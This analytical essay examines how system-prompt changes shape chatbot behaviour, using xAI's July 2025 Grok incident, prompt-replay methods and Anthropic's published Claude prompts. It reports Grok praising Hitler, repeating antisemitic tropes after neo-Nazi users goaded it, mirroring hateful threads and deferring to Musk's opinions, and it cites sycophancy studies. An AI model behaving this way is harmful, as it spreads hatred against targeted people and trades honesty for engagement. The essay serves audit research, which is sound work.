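The published prompt then gained two instructions. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates this edit to Sunday, July 6, but *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a programmer who dated it to Monday.

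By July 8, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. An account called Cindy Steinberg had posted about children who died in floods in Texas. Grok commented on the account's surname, and neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it further. The US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress signed, states that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

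xAI made another change on Monday night that nobody outside the company knew about. Its statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies* (2025), describes an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update mistakenly appended an old set of instructions to that input. The sequence of events was as follows, with Eastern times converted to Pacific.

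| Pacific time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fri, July 4 | Musk announces an improved Grok | NPR |
| Sun, July 6 (or Monday) | The published prompt gains the "politically incorrect" line | NPR, Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Mon, July 7, about 11 PM | A code change appends old instructions | xAI |
| Tue, July 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate | xAI |
| Tue, about 3 PM | A Grok post blames "an earlier model iteration" | Czopek |
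| Tue, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X | xAI |
| Tue, about 4 PM | Grok's account announces that xAI is removing posts and blocking hate speech | Czopek |
| Tue, later | xAI deletes the published line | NPR |
| Wed, July 9 | xAI launches Grok 4, as it had planned before the incident | Czopek |

xAI says 16 hours passed between the code change and the shutdown. Deleting the published line could have tested its effect, but the bot had already stopped writing text replies, so nobody could see whether they improved. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* places the deletion on Tuesday night, and the repository entry is dated July 9.

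This time xAI addressed the weights, calling the fault "independent of the underlying language model" and saying that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If that is true, the other services form a comparison group, because they used the same weights without the appended instructions and did not produce the same behaviour. But those services differed in other ways too. For example, a private chat with Grok does not normally include a thread of posts by neo-Nazis. The Grok post that blamed an earlier model iteration contradicts the company's account, but a chatbot's statement about its own model is poor evidence either way.

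### The right date and perhaps the wrong sentence

Most observers blamed the published line, which was the obvious candidate because it was public, encouraged political incorrectness, and was added just before Grok became extremely offensive. NPR reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from that update, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison's best guess on July 10 was that the "politically incorrect" line and the one about biased media were together responsible.

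On July 12 he added a correction, because xAI had blamed other instructions. The company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning it removed instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour. It identified three from the appended set. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

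According to xAI, these instructions made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hatred. Two of the three instructions make a chatbot match the posts around it, whatever their politics, and on July 8 some of those posts were neo-Nazi.

Outsiders could not have learned this from the public record, because Willison could not find the first of these instructions in xAI's published prompts. The company had opened its prompt repository in May so that the public could review every change, but it updated the files by hand. Willison urged it to publish new prompts automatically whenever it deployed them. Some of the appended text had been public. The sentences about extreme skepticism that Newsday saw in May appear in the July set, which supports xAI's claim that the set was old. The missing instruction must either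 predate the repository or have been used without being published.

The case is a warning about dating causes. Someone who compared Grok's replies before the weekend with its replies on Tuesday would have found an enormous change close to a documented prompt edit. The conclusion that new instructions were responsible would have been right, if xAI's account is correct, but the observer would have picked the wrong instructions. A more detailed series of measurements would have helped, because the two edits began at different times:

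| | Appended set absent | Appended set present |
|---|---|---|
| **Published line absent** | Before July 6: no comparable wave | Never seen in public |
| **Published line present** | July 6 to 11 PM on July 7: complaints of a rightward tilt, hard to date exactly | 11 PM on July 7 to 3:13 PM on July 8: praise for Hitler |

The lower left cell is the most useful to an outsider. For about a day, Grok had the published line without the appended set. Czopek dates the Hitler posts to July 8, after the set arrived, which fits xAI's explanation. The letter from Congress, however, dates the antisemitic threads only to the days after July 4. If some of them appeared before 11 PM on Monday, the appended set cannot have caused those. Timestamps would show whether any did, but many of the posts have been deleted.

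Users' behaviour also changed during the same period. Grok's comments about surnames followed provocative posts from a troll account, and far-right users joined in once they noticed. The published prompt line might have had the same effect on Sunday if those users had been provoking Grok then.

The empty cell at the top right matters too. Nobody outside xAI has seen how Grok behaved with the appended set and without the published line, so the two texts may have reinforced each other. Suppose that Grok's replies to a fixed list of hostile threads were hateful 1% of the time with neither text, 2% with the published line alone, 5% with the appended set alone and 12% with both. An ablation measures the effect of instruction i as

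Δᵢ = f(W, P, C) − f(W, P without i, C).

In this invented case, removing the appended set from the full prompt would cut the rate by 10 points, and removing the published line instead would cut it by 7. These effects add up to 17 points, although the total rise was only 11. Engineers who tested only the appended set would conclude that it was to blame, and outsiders who tested only the published line would conclude the same about that line.

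xAI did not say whether it included the published line in its ablations, or whether that line stayed in the prompt while it tested the others. Nor did it report how many replies it generated, how it scored them or how large the effects were. Even its quotations are loose. The statement attributes one effect to an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, but the appended set contains no such phrase, only the instruction to understand and reflect the tone.

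The company's explanation accounts fairly easily for the worst exchanges. In one of them, a user replying to a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of a social network popular with extremists, asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Musk's remark on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" also fits the explanation. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, and The Decoder mentions antisemitic comments in threads with no clear context for them. A tendency to copy the tone of a thread does not explain those replies well, but the instruction about offending people that the company blamed might, and so might the published line.

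That instruction and the published line have similar meanings, so outside observers were nearly right about the kind of text involved. The difference matters more for judging xAI, which had deliberately added the published line a day or two earlier but said the appended set was added by accident. An accident is the less embarrassing explanation, which is a reason to want the test data but not to think the explanation is false. Ian Bicking, a software developer quoted by Willison, doubted that any prompt edit could push other companies' models so far.

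Explanations of such incidents also become muddled as people repeat them. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July behaviour to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident. After Grok resumed operating, it told a user that deprecated code had made it an "unwitting echo" of extremist posts. This is hardly independent evidence, since it restates the company's own account.

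### What happened when the published line came back

The published line permitting "politically incorrect" statements soon returned in several forms, which offers a rough test of whether it was the cause. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that Grok 4's prompt still allowed such statements after xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's. According to Neumann and colleagues, the "Ask Grok" prompt gained a similar line on July 12. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, which covers a newspaper test that reran Grok's old prompts, reports that a July 15 prompt change allowed such answers again.

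Neither The Decoder nor Willison, both of whom followed Grok's prompts into mid-July, mentions a second wave of praise for Hitler, although Engadget describes trolls who complained about the fix and called for the return of "MechaHitler". If the published line alone had been enough to cause the behaviour, we might have expected it to recur.

This is only weak evidence in xAI's favour, because much else had changed. Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3, so the line was now in a different model's prompt. On July 8 xAI had announced a block on hate speech before Grok posts on X, and such a filter could completely hide a recurrence. xAI also said it had rebuilt the surrounding system and improved its monitoring.

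The wording around the line had changed too. One version xAI introduced after its apology required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The new instructions also discouraged Grok from engaging with users who tried to provoke or manipulate it. Until July 15, the "Ask Grok" prompt contained an instruction never to "parrot the crap from context", which is almost the opposite of the instruction to reflect a post's tone. If Grok stayed calm, any of these changes could have been the reason.

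xAI had a much better test at its disposal. It says that after deleting the appended set it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. Running the same threads on the same weights, with and without the instructions, would avoid nearly all the difficulties above. Gizmodo's *The Day Grok Tried to Be Human* also mentions these simulations, but its source is the company's statement. Results for each combination of the two texts would show whether the published line mattered.

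### How "MechaHitler" outlived the prompt

Soon after its launch, Grok 4 also started to call itself MechaHitler. The cause this time was carry-over from the earlier incident. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet. It found a viral meme about Grok's behaviour a few days before and answered "MechaHitler".

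Grok 3 wrote the posts on July 8, other people shared and joked about them, search engines indexed the resulting posts, and Grok 4 retrieved them. By then xAI had deleted the appended instructions and replaced the model. An observer who asked Grok its name before and after July 8 might have concluded that the fix had failed, or that training had put the name into the new weights. Asking the same question with search turned off would have distinguished these explanations from carry-over through search results.

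Carry-over could in principle also affect the model's weights. Czopek reports that xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X. X now has many posts about MechaHitler, but it is unknown whether a later model learned anything from them.

xAI responded on July 15 with the prompt edit that told Grok to distrust outside sources about itself. The same instruction told it to avoid searching for an answer, and the company later added the words "even when asked". The edit left the meme on the web and tried to stop Grok from looking for it.

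A second fix on the same date addressed how Grok 4 responded when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. It sometimes searched X for Musk's posts, although its prompt did not tell it to consult him and called for sources representing all sides. Willison's best explanation was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide when asked for its own. Small changes in the wording of a question had a large effect. "Who do you support" could trigger the search, while "Who should one support" produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

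xAI's explanation was similar, and its new instruction required responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A developer's comment in the prompt a few days earlier had promised that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company evidently thought that this behaviour came at least partly from the weights. Someone who searched the prompt for a guilty sentence, as so many people had done the week before, would have found nothing.

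### How strong is the evidence from each episode?

The February incident is the best evidence that a prompt edit changed Grok's behaviour. Users read the instruction while it was live, and an engineer confirmed it. The names missing from Grok's answers closely matched the instruction, and they returned when xAI removed it. The measurements were poor, consisting of screenshots and one successful replication by a news site, and a larger update may have arrived at the same time. Still, no other explanation fits nearly as well.

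The May incident comes second. Its effect was far larger than February's, was impossible to mistake for random variation, and started and stopped within a day. But the inserted text is missing, so the episode supports the claim that some inserted instruction took over Grok's replies but can't show which words did so, or whether they were in the system prompt or in a separate analysis that Grok received.

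The July incident ranks last as a natural experiment, even though it left the most documents, because too many things changed at once. Within six days there was an announced improvement of unknown content, a published prompt edit, a hidden one, a surge of hostile users, a new filter and a new model. July is also the only episode in which anyone reports having removed instructions one at a time. If xAI released the test threads, prompts and scores, July could easily rank first, because those tests would be a real experiment and would not rely on when the public changes happened.

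Nobody has independently verified the three accounts, each of which relies on xAI's word at some crucial point. The company says that it tests the bot together with its prompt before each release, so it is unclear how the July 7 change got through. The US Senate letter asked xAI whether it had followed a different process for the May and July updates, and whether its tests had shown any sign of antisemitism beforehand. It also asked what xAI did to keep antisemitic content out of its training data, which the published prompts don't show.

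## What is learned by running old prompts on one fixed model?

xAI's shutdown of the Grok bot in July 2025 hid the effect of deleting the "politically incorrect" line. But anyone who has both versions of a prompt can load each into the same model through the API and ask it the same questions. This is prompt replay. It avoids most of the difficulties of dating changes and ruling out coincidences, at the cost of studying something slightly different from the product that people used.

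### The procedure

The researcher chooses one API model and records its full version name, because a short name may later point to newer weights. The developer's own API is safer to use than a reseller's. Scarso and colleagues first tried OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models, but dropped it when some ratings differed by up to 10 points from those they got directly.

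The next step is to load the dated prompts. xAI's public repository dates each edit, so Willison could link to the exact change of July 15. Everything else in the request should stay the same, including the temperature, the tools and the current date given in many system prompts. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that changing only this date shifted accuracy by up to 6% on multiple-choice questions and 14% on mathematical reasoning. In one comparison, accuracy varied as much between dates as between six wordings of the prompt. A researcher who runs the May prompt with a May date and the July prompt with a July date is therefore changing both the prompt and the date, and either could affect the results.

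The model then answers each question many times under each prompt, in a new conversation every time. Sending the queries in random order prevents a temporary server fault from affecting only one prompt.

Whoever scores the replies should not know which prompt produced them. Klem and Peters (2026) took a similar precaution in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, which compared apps with APIs. A language model scored the replies, and two people checked a sample of the scores without knowing which chatbot wrote each reply or whether it came from the app.

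Refusals need their own category. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and finds that the change between them disappears from the average if refusals count as neutral answers. Leaving refusals out can also mislead. GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the pseudo-scientific claim that Scarso and colleagues tested in 6 of 20 runs and gave it about 17 out of 100 in the others, so its average score understates its reluctance.

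If the two prompts produce different replies, the researcher can look for the responsible line by removing one instruction at a time (ablation). *Beyond Recall* (2026) tested a version of this on written profiles that told Claude Haiku 4.5 how a particular person thinks. In 16 cases, the researchers replaced the sentence that seemed most relevant to a question with neutral text of the same length. They found no clear effect, perhaps because other sentences in the profile made the same point. A line can therefore matter even if removing it alone changes nothing.

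Removing many lines at once helps with this problem. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This result covers only what those evaluations measure. Claude Code's 100-word cap had passed several weeks of internal testing at Anthropic, and engineers found the drop in quality only when they ran a broader set of tests.

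### What the researcher gains and loses by taking control

A replay measures

f(W\*, P₁, C\*) − f(W\*, P₀, C\*),

where W\* is the API model on the day of the test and C\* is everything around it. The researcher decides which prompt each query receives, and can do so by chance. That makes it a controlled experiment and no longer a natural one. No trend, news event or influx of new users can explain a difference between the two sets of replies.

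The researcher can also test prompts that were never used in public, such as July's appended instructions without the published line. Scarso and colleagues could still query Grok 3 through the API in late November 2025, so an outsider could have checked xAI's ablations by testing every combination of the two texts on the same hostile posts.

A researcher who replays old prompts gives up direct evidence of what happened in the deployed product. The replay estimates the effect of the historical edit only if W\* and C\* resemble the weights and surroundings that the product had at the time, or if the differences don't alter the prompt's effect. It can show that an edit is capable of producing a behaviour, but establishing whether it did so on a particular day still takes dates, screenshots and the company's records.

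### How many replies are enough?

Suppose that a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of replies under the old prompt and 5% under the new one. The number of replies needed per prompt is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. The calculation is then

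n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

With only 100 replies per prompt, the researcher would have about a 27% chance of detecting that the new prompt had halved the rate of flattery.

Ablation requires more replies. Testing 20 lines separately takes 21 sets, one for the full prompt and one for each version with one line removed. Twenty tests at the 5% level would also produce one false alarm on average if none of the lines mattered. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 20, reduces this risk but raises the requirement to about 820 replies per version, or some 17,000 in all. That is feasible for a script but not for someone typing questions into an app.

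Asking the same questions under both prompts can reduce the number of questions needed. *FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy in longer conversations, put 200 fixed scenarios to four assistants under a baseline prompt and three prompts that demanded accuracy. On the half that tested sycophancy, every accuracy prompt cut every assistant's failure rate, by 22 to 65 points. The study used McNemar's test, which counts only the scenarios where two prompts led to different outcomes. In the flattery example, if 7% of questions drew flattery only under the old prompt and 2% only under the new one, about 280 questions, each asked once under each prompt, would be enough.

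Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Asking each of 41 questions ten times produces 410 replies, but if the model nearly always repeats itself, we would learn little more about how it answers political questions in general than we would from 41 replies. Klem and Peters used 1,000 posts for each of their measures, and their analysis accounted for the similarity of replies to the same post.

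### The New York Times test of Grok

In the best-known replay, the New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, for its September 2025 article *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. According to The Decoder, the reporters asked the questions through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had introduced on different dates.

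By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData, a site about statistics and graphics, reports that the answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

Some individual answers changed sharply. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May 16 prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

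The drift to the right was uneven. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and that this shift was undone within days. The update was probably the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line. If so, the replay revealed an effect that could not be observed in the bot itself, which was disabled. We can't tell from the replay whether that line caused the praise for Hitler, because survey questions are very different from a thread full of neo-Nazis, and the appended instructions were not among the published prompts.

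Answers moved in both directions, which suggests that such instructions are a crude way to control a chatbot's politics. The narrowest split consistent with these reports is 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left, which would by itself be weak evidence of a shift to the right. If each of the 35 answers were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The pattern by topic is harder to attribute to chance. An average over all 41 questions would have hidden much of that pattern, because movements to the left would have cancelled movements to the right.

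One possible reason is that "politically incorrect" doesn't name a policy or a party. The model has to infer from its training what the phrase implies for taxes or abortion, and it may not reach the answer the developer intended. The July 11 prompt also told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. On social issues, a model that relies more on its own judgement may fall back on views it learned in training, and Grok's answers there still leaned left. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, "It's not that easy to control," as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). These explanations are guesses, because xAI changed several lines between May and July 11 and the reported results compare whole prompts. Ablations scored by topic would show which line changed which answers.

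The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the claim that the instructions contribute to the slant, since the answers changed without them, but it can't show that the slant was deliberate. The evidence of intent is Musk's public complaints about particular answers and his promises to fix them. WUSF (2025), a public radio station, describes one case. Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised a fix by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

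None of these accounts names the API model, explains how the reporters placed an answer to the left or right, or gives the number of runs per question. eWeek and WUSF both mention thousands of answers. If the Times tested six versions, including the one without a prompt, asking every question once would produce 246 answers, so 2,000 answers would mean about eight runs per question on each version. Eight runs are enough to show that an answer has flipped from always A to always B, but they can't distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 50%.

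Which model the reporters used matters because xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9. If they ran every prompt on one model, they probably tested some prompts on a model that xAI had never publicly deployed with them. If they switched models, the comparison mixes the effects of the prompts with the effects of training.

### Detecting a change without knowing its direction

The Times had to place each answer on a political scale. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) avoids this by testing only whether two sets of replies differ, using a method from earlier work on detecting stolen prompts. The model answers five open questions several times under each of two prompts. A second model converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers average the embeddings for each prompt and calculate how similar the two averages are.

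To find out whether the similarity is unusually low, they pool the answers to each question, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the similarity, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones, and a value below 0.05 counts as a detected change. Because they shuffle answers only within a question, differences between topics can't be detected as a change.

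In their most realistic experiment, Kröger and Barkett compared the published Grok 4 prompt with a version they had edited by hand to reflect a conservative Christian worldview. The edited prompt included an instruction to prioritise "traditional values", and they rewrote four other instructions in the same spirit. The test flagged all 37 comparisons between the two prompts and none of the 13 control comparisons, in which both sets of replies came from the same prompt.

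This score is impressive, but the task was fairly easy. All 37 detections were of the same edit, which was much more heavy-handed than a single line about media bias. None of the 13 controls produced a false alarm, but with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. In the larger experiments with short, artificial prompts, the test was right in 95% to 100% of comparisons, with at most one false alarm per model.

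The test is also too sensitive for some purposes. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. Their two Grok prompts differ in small ways that have nothing to do with ideology, such as a missing "simply" in a sentence about subscription prices. A third prompt with only these trivial changes would have shown whether they contributed to the result. The "neutral" prompt was xAI's own and contained the line about politically incorrect claims, so the experiment measures departure from xAI's choices rather than from neutrality. An auditor could use the method on a live chatbot to decide when to look more closely, but someone would still have to read the replies to learn what had changed.

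### An even-handedness prompt with two effects

One replay shows why a single score may not be enough. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. They measured sentiment consistency, which is whether the model uses the same tone and framing for both sides, and helpfulness consistency, which is how fully it engages with the requests. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 through the API without a system prompt and again with the even-handedness instructions from the Claude app.

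| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 51.6% |

With Anthropic's instructions, Claude treated the two sides more alike in tone but gave less helpful answers, so the average suggests that the instructions did nothing. Phan and colleagues describe this combination as a known way of appearing balanced, in which a model hedges every political answer and so scores well on tone and badly on helpfulness. Like the Times test, the result shows that a prompt can have effects that cancel out in a total. It doesn't show that the instructions fail in the app, where they appear alongside many others.

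### What a replay leaves out

The API only approximates the product. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both their apps and their APIs, and found that the apps were generally more sycophantic, though not always. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app on one measure, telling both parties to a conflict that they were not at fault in 43% of cases, compared with 82.3% through the API. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim that Scarso and colleagues tested in all 15 web runs, but rated it 25 in every API run.

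Such gaps don't necessarily invalidate a replay, because it compares both prompts under the same conditions. They matter when a prompt's effect depends on the starting rate. A prompt that makes a model more accommodating can add at most 18 points to a rate of 82%, but up to 57 points to a rate of 43%.

Leaving out threads and search results is a more serious problem for Grok. A replay that sends only a survey question omits the surrounding posts, which were essential to the July incident. Researchers can paste surviving threads into the API request. Live search can instead add material that the original run didn't have. If researchers run a May prompt in September, the model may find articles about its own behaviour in May. Saved search results would avoid this, but it seems nobody kept them.

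Once a developer withdraws a model from its API, outsiders can no longer test it unless the company has released the weights. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* could compare two Grok releases only because its author had tested the earlier one with the same scripts and saved the conversations. Researchers can still score saved replies in new ways, but they can't use them to ask new questions or run ablations.

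Finally, a replay requires the correct prompt text. xAI's archive omitted at least one instruction that the company later blamed for the July posts. For developers that publish nothing, researchers depend on collections of leaked and reconstructed prompts, such as the four collections that Patsakis and colleagues combined. Any error in a prompt's wording or date carries over into the result. Kröger and Barkett wrote their own biased prompt partly because xAI never released the one behind the "white genocide" replies of May 2025.

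## What comparisons do Anthropic's published Claude prompts allow?

Researchers need the exact text of old prompts to replay them, and Anthropic keeps an unusually long public record of it. The company began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that the first entries covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and were all dated July 12. Later entries also have a model and a date, so anyone can compare two versions.

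The archive covers Claude's website and its desktop and mobile apps, but not the API. It also lacks the separate prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, as Willison pointed out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026).

### What the published text leaves out

Anthropic explains on the archive's index page that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, get unpublished versions. An earlier wording of the page didn't mention this, so people who compared prompts then could easily have assumed that every app user got the published text.

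Anthropic doesn't say how many chats use the published version or how the others differ from it. An observer who tests Claude with search turned on is therefore testing a prompt they haven't read. A line added to the archive may have reached the other versions on the same day, on a different day or not at all.

The archive also omits the description that the model reads for each of its tools. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude, when asked to list its tools, named 23, from a weather service to a recipe display. The published prompts list six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send to Claude mid-conversation, for example when a classifier flags a message, but don't include the wording of the reminders.

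Patsakis and colleagues estimated how much Anthropic's published Claude prompts leave out by comparing five of them with leaked copies. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, 76% to 94% of the published five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked copy, a good sign that the leaks were largely genuine. For Sonnet 4.6, the share was 38%. Safety rules made up about a third of the published words but 9% of the leaked ones. Instructions for tools made up more than half of the leaked words.

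We can write the prompt as two parts, P = (K, U), where K is the published core and U is everything unpublished. An entry in the archive documents a change from K₀ to K₁, but a before-and-after comparison in the app measures

f(W, K₁, U₁, C) − f(W, K₀, U₀, C).

The change in the chatbot's behavior after a published edit equals the effect of that edit only if the unpublished part of the prompt stayed the same, and readers can't tell from the archive whether it did. Replaying the published prompts through the API avoids this problem by leaving out the unpublished part, but it then measures the edit's effect without the thousands of words that normally surround it.

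### Edits to an unchanged model, and prompts for a new one

Some entries in the archive are edits that Anthropic made while the model stayed the same. Others were released with a new model, so comparing the chatbot's behavior before and after can't isolate the prompt's effect.

*Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) makes it easy to distinguish changes between models from revisions to one model's prompt. Willison converted Anthropic's page into files for Git, the software programmers use to track changes, and set each version's date in Git to match its publication. He rebuilt the collection in September 2026. The history of a model family, such as Opus, covers successive models. Each model version also has its own file, which changes only when Anthropic revises that model's prompt. The file for Opus 4 contains two such revisions.

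The table gives examples of both. The dates come from Willison's posts and from Anthropic's pages for individual models: *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), the Spanish-language *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) and the German-language *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic ranks its Fable line of models above Opus in capability.

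| Date | Model | New model? | Main changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 19, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | No | A line about rude users |
| Jan 18, 2026 | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | No | For Haiku: product facts, user settings, a note on reminders |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Yes | Prompt for the new model |
| Apr 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Yes | Brevity, fewer clarifying questions, child safety |
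| Sep 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Yes | Song lyrics, copyrighted characters, brevity |
| Oct 7, 2026 | Haiku 4.5 | No | Children's medicines, child safety, weapons, self-harm |
| Oct 23, 2026 | Haiku 4.5 | No | Product facts |
| Nov 9, 2026 | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | No | Names of the newest models |

"No" in the third column is based on Anthropic's labels. All four Haiku prompts from 2026 give the same dated model version, which is decent evidence that the weights didn't change, though Vasilyev's results for Sonnet 5 suggest that weights can differ under the same name.

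### Two edits that someone could have measured

The edit of November 19, 2025 to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 added a line saying that Claude "doesn't need to apologize" to people who are unnecessarily rude and can insist on kindness and dignity (Willison, 2025). An observer could have sent both models a fixed set of insulting messages before and after the edit and counted the replies that contained an apology. Opus 4.5 doesn't allow this comparison because its prompt included the line from the start. The line permits Claude not to apologize but doesn't require it, so its effect might have been small even if the instruction worked.

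The Haiku edit of October 7, 2026 allows a sharper prediction. The January prompt had no rule about medicine doses. Under the October prompt, Claude may give a dose for a child only if the product's label is in the conversation, either from a search or from the user. Otherwise it should give no amount, even one it remembers or calculates from the child's weight, and should suggest a pharmacist or doctor. Adults who ask about their own medicine still get the standard dose.

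Questions from adults therefore provide a comparison group within the same chatbot. With search turned off, an observer could measure how often Claude states a dose and calculate

(child after − child before) − (adult after − adult before).

If Claude had simply become more cautious about medicine, both rates would fall. If the new rule worked, only the rate for children would.

The same edit also made many other changes. Anthropic turned a short paragraph on child safety into a list of eight strict rules, and added or expanded instructions on conventional weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm and eating disorders. A researcher who measured refusals in general could not tell which of these changes caused a difference. Questions about children's doses allow a more reliable comparison because few other lines in the prompt affect the answers.

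Anthropic published no measurements with either edit, and nobody else seems to have tested them. A replay may still be possible, but a live comparison would need replies saved before the edit.

The Haiku edits of October 23 and November 9 could serve as placebo tests. They changed only product information, such as a mention of voice mode and the names of newer models, so Claude's answers about medicine should have stayed the same. A sudden change in those answers on either date would suggest that something other than the published prompt had changed.

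Fable 5.2 also launched on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) has an entry with the same date. Anthropic apparently updates old prompts so that older models can name the new one. These edits don't change the older model's weights, but they coincide with new users, heavier traffic and possible changes to routing. The other Claude models also make a poor comparison group if Anthropic edits their prompts on the same day.

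### How much text changes at a time

Anthropic's published archive contains 12 dated Sonnet prompts from July 2024 to May 2026, roughly one every two months, and nine Opus prompts. Patsakis and colleagues measured the turnover between consecutive prompts, counting the words added plus the words removed. Turnover averaged 1,319 words for Sonnet and 1,424 for Opus. The Opus figure consists of about 1,000 words added and 420 removed, in prompts about 3,000 words long. These averages include both edits to an existing model's prompt and changes from one model's prompt to a new model's.

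Leaked prompts seem to change much more. The average change was 15,049 words for Claude, 9,632 for ChatGPT and 1,940 for Grok. Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a record of what the companies did, because the leaked copies may be partial or reconstructed. They also measured only the text and leave open whether any of the changes affected behaviour.

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the published prompt grew by 859 words, while the leaked one grew by 6,987 (16,946 added and 9,959 removed). Most of the added words concerned tools, but Willison believed that the list of tools had not changed. Anthropic may have rewritten the descriptions, or the people who extracted the two copies may have had different features turned on.

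### The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

When Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 as the newest Opus model on April 16, 2026, users of the Claude apps got new weights and a new prompt at the same time. Willison compared the published prompts and found several new instructions. They told Claude to attempt a task when minor details were missing, without questioning the user first, to search for a suitable tool before saying that it lacked a capability, and to keep its answers concise. They also allowed it to decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question.

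If Opus 4.7 asked fewer clarifying questions in the app than Opus 4.6 had, either the new instruction or the new weights could be responsible. Anthropic later added a similar section on clarifying questions to the Opus 4.6 prompt, and its page for that model shows the section was there by November 9, 2026. Comparing Opus 4.6 before and after that edit would estimate the instruction's effect with the old weights, and so how much of the original difference it could explain. However, the section's wording is not identical to Opus 4.7's, and other lines of the prompt had also changed.

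The conciseness instruction is easier to misread because it may only have offset a change in the weights. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as quite verbose compared with its predecessor, but someone who compared only the prompts might expect it to be the more concise model.

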